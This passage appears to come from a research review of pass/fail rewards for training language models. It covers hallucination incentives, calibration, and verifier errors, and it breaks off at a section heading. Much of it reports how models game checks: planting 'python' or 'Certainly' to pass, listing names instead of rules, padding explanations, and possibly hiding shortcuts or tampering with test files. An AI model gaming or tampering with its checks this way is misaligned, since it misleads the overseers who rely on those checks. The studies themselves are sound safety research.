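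In both projects that found pass/fail rewards more robust, models still gamed them. When Chen and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. This lowered both its error rate and the quality of its answers. A stronger penalty prevented this, so some of the protection in their main results came from the penalty rather than from having only two reward values.

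Zhang and colleagues gave their chatbot a second yes/no reward for sounding human. When an existing language model judged the replies, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They then trained their own judge, which saw each reply without the preceding conversation. It judged about 91% of test examples correctly, but the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in context. They had to let the judge see the conversation, which changed what counted as a pass, but the reward still had only two values.

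## Behaviour that a pass mark encourages

A pass mark can distort behaviour even when the verifier makes no mistakes, because the developer may care about differences between attempts that get the same mark. For example, an honest "I don't know" is usually better than a confident falsehood, and clear code is better than code that nobody can maintain.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing has an expected reward of $p$ and abstaining has a reward of 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero.

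In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to help explain why language models so often produce confident falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it covers, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

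If the training reward is itself pass/fail, the incentive is more direct. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives one correct guess, five wrong guesses and two responses of "I don't know". Under the common method of comparing each mark with the group's average, the correct guess gets a weight of about +2.65 and each of the other seven responses gets about −0.38. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong guess. The model becomes more likely to answer this question correctly, but it may also become more likely to answer other questions, including ones where it can only guess.

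A revised version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how misleading accuracy can be. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

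o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its accuracy was lower in the first test because it withheld guesses, not because it had less knowledge.

### The threshold that a penalty creates

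The usual remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, then answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}=t.$$

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. To get a threshold $t$, the developer sets the penalty to $t/(1-t)$.

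Adding $L$ to all three scores and dividing by $1+L$ leaves the incentives unchanged. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns $t$, so the threshold is the middle value that a designer has to choose whenever there are three outcomes. A pass/fail reward can only set $t$ to 0 or 1. If $t$ is 0, the model should always guess, and if $t$ is 1, it should abstain unless it is certain. Chen and colleagues created roughly this second incentive with a verifier that passed "I don't know".

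The right threshold depends on how people will use the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust to it.

To test this, they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers, but it also threw away some correct ones. They scored the models first by accuracy, without mentioning the scoring, and then with a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer:

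| Model | Accuracy, without the check | Accuracy, with it | Penalised score, without the check | Penalised score, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it, while one who judged it by the penalised score would adopt it.

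Stating the penalty doesn't make a model good at judging how likely it is to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a different pattern in Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model. With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When a threshold was stated, the model's confidence counted about two thirds as much as the threshold in its decisions, which made it somewhat too cautious.

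### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. The user can then decide which answers to rely on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this by adding a second term to the pass/fail reward. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

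$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

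The pass/fail term is necessary here because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, that deliberately wrong answer would score higher than some honest ones even with the pass/fail term. It would get a reward of 0, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

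Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many answers would be uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right:

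| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The extra Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Pass/fail training made calibration worse on the unfamiliar questions, as one would expect if it teaches a model to answer confidently in general. In a second experiment on mathematics, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73%.

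Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward, not from the model's extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the pass/fail model to reason that way only reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the Brier term had an error of only 0.09 even without that reasoning. However, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

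### No credit beyond the line

Having only two possible rewards stops a policy from chasing inflated scores, but it also removes any reward for real improvements to an attempt that already passes. Suppose a model can fix a bug in two ways. A clean fix passes the tests 90% of the time, and a messy, unmaintainable one passes 92% of the time. The messy fix has the higher expected reward, no matter how messy it is. If both passed equally often, the reward would favour neither, so pass/fail training ignores code quality but doesn't necessarily make it worse.

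METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how far passing code can fall short in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 solutions by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted years before, and they were not told which solutions were human and which were AI.

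The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that about half of the passing solutions would not have been accepted.

Part of this gap comes from solutions that should have failed the tests, because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Other solutions worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly improved, but many solutions that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

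The comparison shows that a developer who saw only the test results would have missed the difference in quality, but it doesn't show that pass/fail training caused the poor quality. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

### Pass marks in schools

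When a school's rating depends on how many pupils reach a set standard, a teacher can raise the rating most by helping pupils who are just below that standard. Extra help for a pupil who is certain to pass, or almost certain to fail, does little or nothing to the rating.

In *Left Behind By Design* (2007), Neal and Schanzenbach looked for this effect by comparing Chicago fifth-graders' scores before and after such ratings were introduced. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did no better in mathematics or reading, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. They conclude that the choice of standard affects how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities.

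A cutoff can also put pressure on markers. To graduate in New York, pupils needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100 on each of five Regents exams, depending on the diploma and the year. Teachers at their own schools marked the papers. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Education, reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

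In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs to estimate how many pupils would have scored just above and just below each cutoff under neutral marking. Pupils couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. From the shortage of scores just below the cutoffs and the excess just above them, the researchers estimated that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have just missed a cutoff, or about 6% of all the exams.

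In 2011 the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. Schools' ratings and teachers' bonuses didn't explain the pattern well, and Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to help their pupils.

They used the timing of these reforms to estimate the effect of the extra points. A raised score made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma. They attribute the harm to some pupils who should have repeated a basic course but moved on without learning it.

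### Whether a modest goal limits effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system won't necessarily stop once it has reached the pass mark, even if nothing beyond it counts. His example is an AI system whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. Recounting would make success slightly more probable, and so would building better instruments for counting. Because the goal limits only the number of paperclips, a system that maximises the probability of success prefers any plan that raises it, even from 99.999% to 99.9999%, and even if the plan uses enormous resources.

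One reply is to penalise extra effort. Suppose the system starts with a 1% chance of having failed, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second 0.0009, the third 0.00009 and the fourth 0.000009. If each check carries a penalty of 0.00001, the system makes three and stops. But the penalty has to cover everything that people would mind losing. If it covers only the system's own computing time, the system could still gain by getting other machines to do the checking.

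Another reply is to ask for a plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objects that extreme plans also meet this standard, and nothing in the rule favours modest ones. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a way around this called a quantilizer, which takes a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might use, and picks at random from the best tenth. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary range. If a dangerous plan had a one-in-a-million chance there, it now has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. However, the system will also rarely find an unusually good plan.

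Bostrom's argument is about an ideal maximiser, which compares all the available plans and judges them only by their probability of success. Pass/fail training puts very little direct pressure on a policy to become one. If a policy already passes 99.9% of the time, more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts get identical marks and so provide no training signal. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$, training raises the probability of a plan that is certain to pass, relative to one that passes 99.9% of the time, by a factor of only $e^{0.01}$, or about 1%. The argument applies more strongly to a system that chooses its actions by searching for the plan most likely to succeed, however its developers trained it.

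## How training amplifies wrong answers that pass

In the idealised optimum for a pass/fail reward, the share of passing answers that are wrong stays the same on each question as it was before training. Actual training can lower that share, leave it unchanged, or raise it until nearly every passing answer is wrong. Much depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes.

### What one update does to an accepted error

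Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer's mark with its group's average. It gives every passing answer in a group the same positive weight, so it favours a wrong answer that passes as much as a correct one.

When the only answer that passes is wrong, training reinforces only that wrong answer. This is most likely on hard questions, where the model seldom finds the correct answer.

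Gupta and Joshi cite a proof that GRPO raises a model's success rate above its starting point. They point out that the proof holds for any pass/fail reward, so "success" only means passing the verifier. GRPO therefore reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and that its mistakes are random, so nothing else about an answer affects its chance of passing. A policy that is correct with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

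$$0.3 + p\,(0.9-0.3).$$

This is the earlier formula for two outcomes, with rewards of 0.9 for success and 0.3 for failure. All kinds of wrong answer pass equally often, so the policy can raise its expected reward only by being right more often. On a single question, the two-outcome guarantee therefore still holds with random errors, as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones.

The difference between the two pass rates, here 0.6, is known as Youden's index, or $J$. It is the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that pass) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that pass). Let $w$ be the probability of a wrong answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model GRPO changes it at the rate

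$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. By their estimate, training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

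Gupta and Joshi tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with randomly altered marks, and the direction of learning reversed at $J=0$. But real training runs are limited in length, so slower learning can still leave a worse model. Their model scored 20.8 with accurate marks. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were correct answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked correct.

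Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. The final score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.85% to 72.02%. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30% of the marks, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

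### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Many real verifiers make mistakes that depend on what an answer looks like, and a model can learn to write answers that trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in an otherwise perfect verifier to see how they would affect training.

Their task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a method closely related to GRPO, using four answers per question. They then tested each trained model on 500 new questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

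| Mistake planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| rejects correct answers that use a common way of formatting equations | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
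| accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of problems correctly at the sampling setting used in training. Random mistakes and wrongly rejected formats mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic.

The "Certainly" and within-10% mistakes caused accuracy to plateau after an initial improvement. Soon almost every answer passed, whether right or wrong, so the groups had no differences left for the model to learn from. With the 10% tolerance, this happened by about step 50.

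The "python" mistake caused a collapse. The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an ordinary solution, which was often correct.

### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, while one that accepted answers containing "python" ruined both models, even though it could make few mistakes at first. Egashira and colleagues attribute such differences to how common the triggering behaviour is before training and how strongly it is associated with correct answers. They measure this association by conditional advantage, the average weight a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are better than average.

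They tested the idea by using dozens of short phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that makes any answer pass | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

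The first phrase comes from the instructions in the prompt, which the model learned to repeat endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign, but it was rarer, and training on correct answers made it rarer still. The last two phrases appear in ordinary correct working and became more common as it did. Learning then stalled because every answer passed.

In another test, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the right value so that it accepted near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, so the initial error rate fell. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model's estimates in one direction.

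$J$ at the start of training can also be misleadingly low. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answers passed and $J$ was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language detector misidentified. Both models learned more slowly but didn't collapse.

The same mistake can affect models differently. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that mistake didn't harm it. The same kinds of mistake again caused delay, plateau and collapse in OLMo3-32B, a much larger model. All of these experiments used one arithmetic task and mistakes the researchers designed.

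### Gaps in real tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems for 400 steps, once with the original tests and once with the extended set, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

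The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward in training. But the model trained on them was 0.20 points worse when both models were scored with extra tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74. Both models had improved during training, so the small gap doesn't mean that both had failed.

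About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that only 48% were certainly wrong, because the extra tests had faults. The share of rewarded programs that were hacks was therefore probably closer to 7%. That share didn't grow over the 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in follow-up runs with two other models.

Training also doesn't seem to have taught the models these errors. When Zhang sampled programs from the models before training and kept those that passed the original tests, most of the characteristic wrong outputs already appeared, about as often as after training. In one large group of 55 wrong programs, no two were the same, so the model hadn't converged on a single trick.

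The results probably differ from those of Egashira and colleagues because the word "python" worked on every question, whereas a missing test for one programming problem rewards a mistake that is little help on the next. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests. Training therefore sometimes pushed only towards suspect answers, but this didn't develop into a general habit.

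These results cover small models and short runs, so they don't show that gaps in tests are harmless in general. One model improved 1.6 points less on unfamiliar problems with known gaps when it had trained on the original tests, which hints at damage. But a second model showed the opposite pattern, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Following every attempt with an exact check

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which every training attempt can be scored exactly. The model has to name the features of a request, such as the user's role, that led a computer system to allow or block it. With ten features there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features determined each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps using rewards from various flawed verifiers. They also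 scored every attempt with the exact check, but those scores didn't affect the training.

One flawed verifier gave a graded score for naming enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. By the end of training, this verifier's average score was 0.94, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871.

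A pass/fail verifier checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, "allow" or "block". It therefore accepted explanations that gave the right decision for the wrong reasons. Almost every attempt soon passed, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. The model's exact score ended at 0.714, close to where it started. The pass/fail reward gave no incentive to pad explanations, but it didn't correct the bad ones either.

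Such a stalled run isn't always safe. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, one model trained on the pass/fail check ended 0.094 below the model trained on the exact score. The pass rate didn't reflect this loss, which was as large as the one padding caused in the matching run. The damage from padding also varied a lot. It was 0.218 in the original experiment but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

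### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues work out when training raises acceptance while lowering correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training always follows the direction that raises expected reward fastest, without sampling noise. If $a$ is the probability that an answer passes and $q$ is the hacked share, the probability of a correct answer is $a(1-q)$. A small change in training alters it by approximately

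$$(1-q)\,\Delta a \;-\; a\,\Delta q.$$

The first term is the gain from more answers passing, and the second is the loss from more of the passing answers being wrong. Correctness falls when the second is larger. Suppose 60% of answers pass and a sixth of those are wrong. A rise of one percentage point in the pass rate then adds about 0.83 points to correctness, but a rise of more than about 1.4 points in the share of passing answers that are wrong would outweigh that gain.

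A question with only three possible answers, one correct, one accepted error and one rejected, shows what changes the hacked share. The model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The idealised optimum adds the same amount, $1/\beta$, to the scores of both accepted answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. But a training step raises each accepted answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, because training can reward only answers the model produces. If the error is twice as common as the correct answer, its score rises twice as fast, so the ratio of errors to correct answers grows.

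Solving the equations for this example shows how far the results can differ from the idealised optimum by the time 99% of answers pass:

| Correct, accepted error and rejected at the start | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share at 99% acceptance | Correct at 99% acceptance | Correct if the share had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 1%, 79% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 57% | 72% | 28% | 42% |
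| 0.1%, 1%, 98.9% | 91% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9% |

In the first row, training nearly eliminates the error and does better than the idealised optimum. In the second row, correctness rises from 30% to about 35% by the time 90% of answers pass, then falls to 28%, so a developer who checked the model's real accuracy early would have seen it improving.

Rad and colleagues find the same effect among several correct ways of solving a problem, where plain GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at first. They also show that a version of the update with a KL penalty on each step treats equally rewarded answers alike. Because each answer competes separately, the total share of errors doesn't determine which answer wins. If the 40% in the second row were ten different errors at 4% each, the correct answer would be the most common and would win.

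In a real model, learning one answer also affects others, because they depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues account for this by describing each kind of answer by the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make it more likely. Call these directions $s_G$ for correct answers, $s_H$ for accepted errors and $s_N$ for rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

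$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 \;>\;0.$$

They call the second term "hack bias". It is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share because errors influence each update more when they make up more of the accepted answers. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce themselves.

The first term, "leakage", is positive when learning to favour correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter and accepted errors shorter still, learning to be brief helps the accepted errors most. Leakage is negative if, say, correct answers show their working and the other two kinds don't, because learning to show working then helps correct answers most.

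In the three-answer example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows if it is above one half. Moya and colleagues also ran a simulation in which leakage began at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, which lowers the threshold to one quarter. When the hacked share started at 0.1, correctness and acceptance rose together. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

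Their language-model experiment produced a much larger shift. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them, so the model could pass easily by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% wrong but accepted, and 40% rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, it passed 99.4% of the time on new prompts but was correct only 2.2% of the time, which put the hacked share at about 98%. The researchers deliberately made the error easy to find, so the result shows that such a shift can happen but not how often.

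A penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits these changes, but a weak one guarantees little. Moya and colleagues prove that the probability of an accepted error can't change by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a_0}{2\beta}},$$

where $a_0$ is the acceptance rate at the start. If that is 21% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is about 2, which says nothing about a probability. To keep the change below 0.1, $\beta$ would have to be about 40, and the model would then learn very little.

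### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer who has only the record of a training run can't be sure of spotting the wrong answers that passed, even if the record includes every question, answer, mark and parameter update.

The proof compares two possible training runs. In one, every accepted answer is correct. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong, but the verifier gives the same marks. Both runs start with the same model and the same random choices, so the first answers, their marks and the resulting updates are identical. The same is true of every later step. Any alarm that relies only on the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the errors.

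Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the pass/fail record alone. If every correct accepted answer were wrong and every wrong one were correct, the record would be the same, so a method that uses only the record and judges an answer correctly in one case would misjudge it in the other. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including a drift penalty, is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. An adjustment that did so in one case would reduce correct answers and spare wrong ones in the other.

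These are limits on what a method can guarantee when nobody knows anything about the task beyond the verifier's marks, but people usually know more. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints the first number on a list can tell that it doesn't look for the largest. That knowledge comes from understanding the task, and to use it, a developer has to read the answers or check some of them in another way.

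### The kind of error and the error rate

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but when the verifier accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce, training plateaus or collapses. A third kind of error, which includes the gaps in Zhang's tests, affects particular questions but gives the model no trick to learn. These errors do little harm or reduce accuracy gradually. In one study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model itself had given. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

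The error rate still matters among errors of the same kind, as that example shows. One study found that random errors can also reduce performance, with losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, when training had a fixed length and a drift penalty.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and verifier. The studies' methods differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the results, not their size.

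Relying on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models respond unusually to training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so they should have taught it nothing, and models from two other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the benchmark may have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. So a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a flawed verifier has done no harm.

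## How AI systems exploit the check

A model can pass a flawed check by giving answers that meet only its literal terms. If the model can also access the files or systems that do the checking, it can tamper with them instead.

### Checks that test only a symptom

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a minimal rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks whether it gets every direction right. An answer that just names the eastbound trains therefore passes, although it contains no rule.

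To find such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other features, and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one.

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles and 458 from the harder half. Shortcuts also became more common when a model reasoned for longer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at three settings of reasoning effort:

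| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts on all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Hardest 250 really solved | Hacked share on the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| medium | 32 | 18 | 23% | about 24% |
| high | 84 | 59 | 44% | about 35% |

(The paper gives 84 for high effort, but its counts by difficulty add up to 83.) The extra reasoning produced many more real solutions as well as more shortcuts, but a developer who relied on the original verifier would have overestimated the improvement. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5 nano, took shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and really solved about 3% of them. The full GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in all.

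Some shortcuts looked like rules, but their conditions only named individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. A less worrying explanation is that the puzzle required a rule, so the model wrote its list in that format.

They attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they class as trained without it, took none. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two openly documented Olmo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. A later Olmo model with longer RLVR training took 13.

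A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. The gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. When the verifier renamed the trains before marking each answer, the gap stayed near zero. In this model, the flaw in the check was enough to produce the shortcuts, and fixing it prevented them.

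The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one pair of runs. The repair also catches only answers that list names. A long answer that identified each eastbound train by its particular colours and shapes would still pass after the renaming, even if a much shorter rule explained all of them.

Formal proofs have a similar gap. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. A policy that can't trick the proof checker may therefore still be rewarded for proving the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which were proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them achieved nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

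### Missing tests

A program's test suite can measure the right thing but leave out most cases. Researchers often compare models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when one group expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.

The tests for larger projects have such gaps too. In another study, an automated attacker looked for fixes that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled problems with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. These rates come from a deliberate search, and a model in training may never come across the same gaps.

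The same benchmark also has the opposite fault of rejecting correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because many of the tests it audited had this fault and models had seen some of the problems in training. A model can't learn to program better from a test that rejects correct solutions, but it might learn to guess what the test's author expected.

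### Judges that accept empty answers

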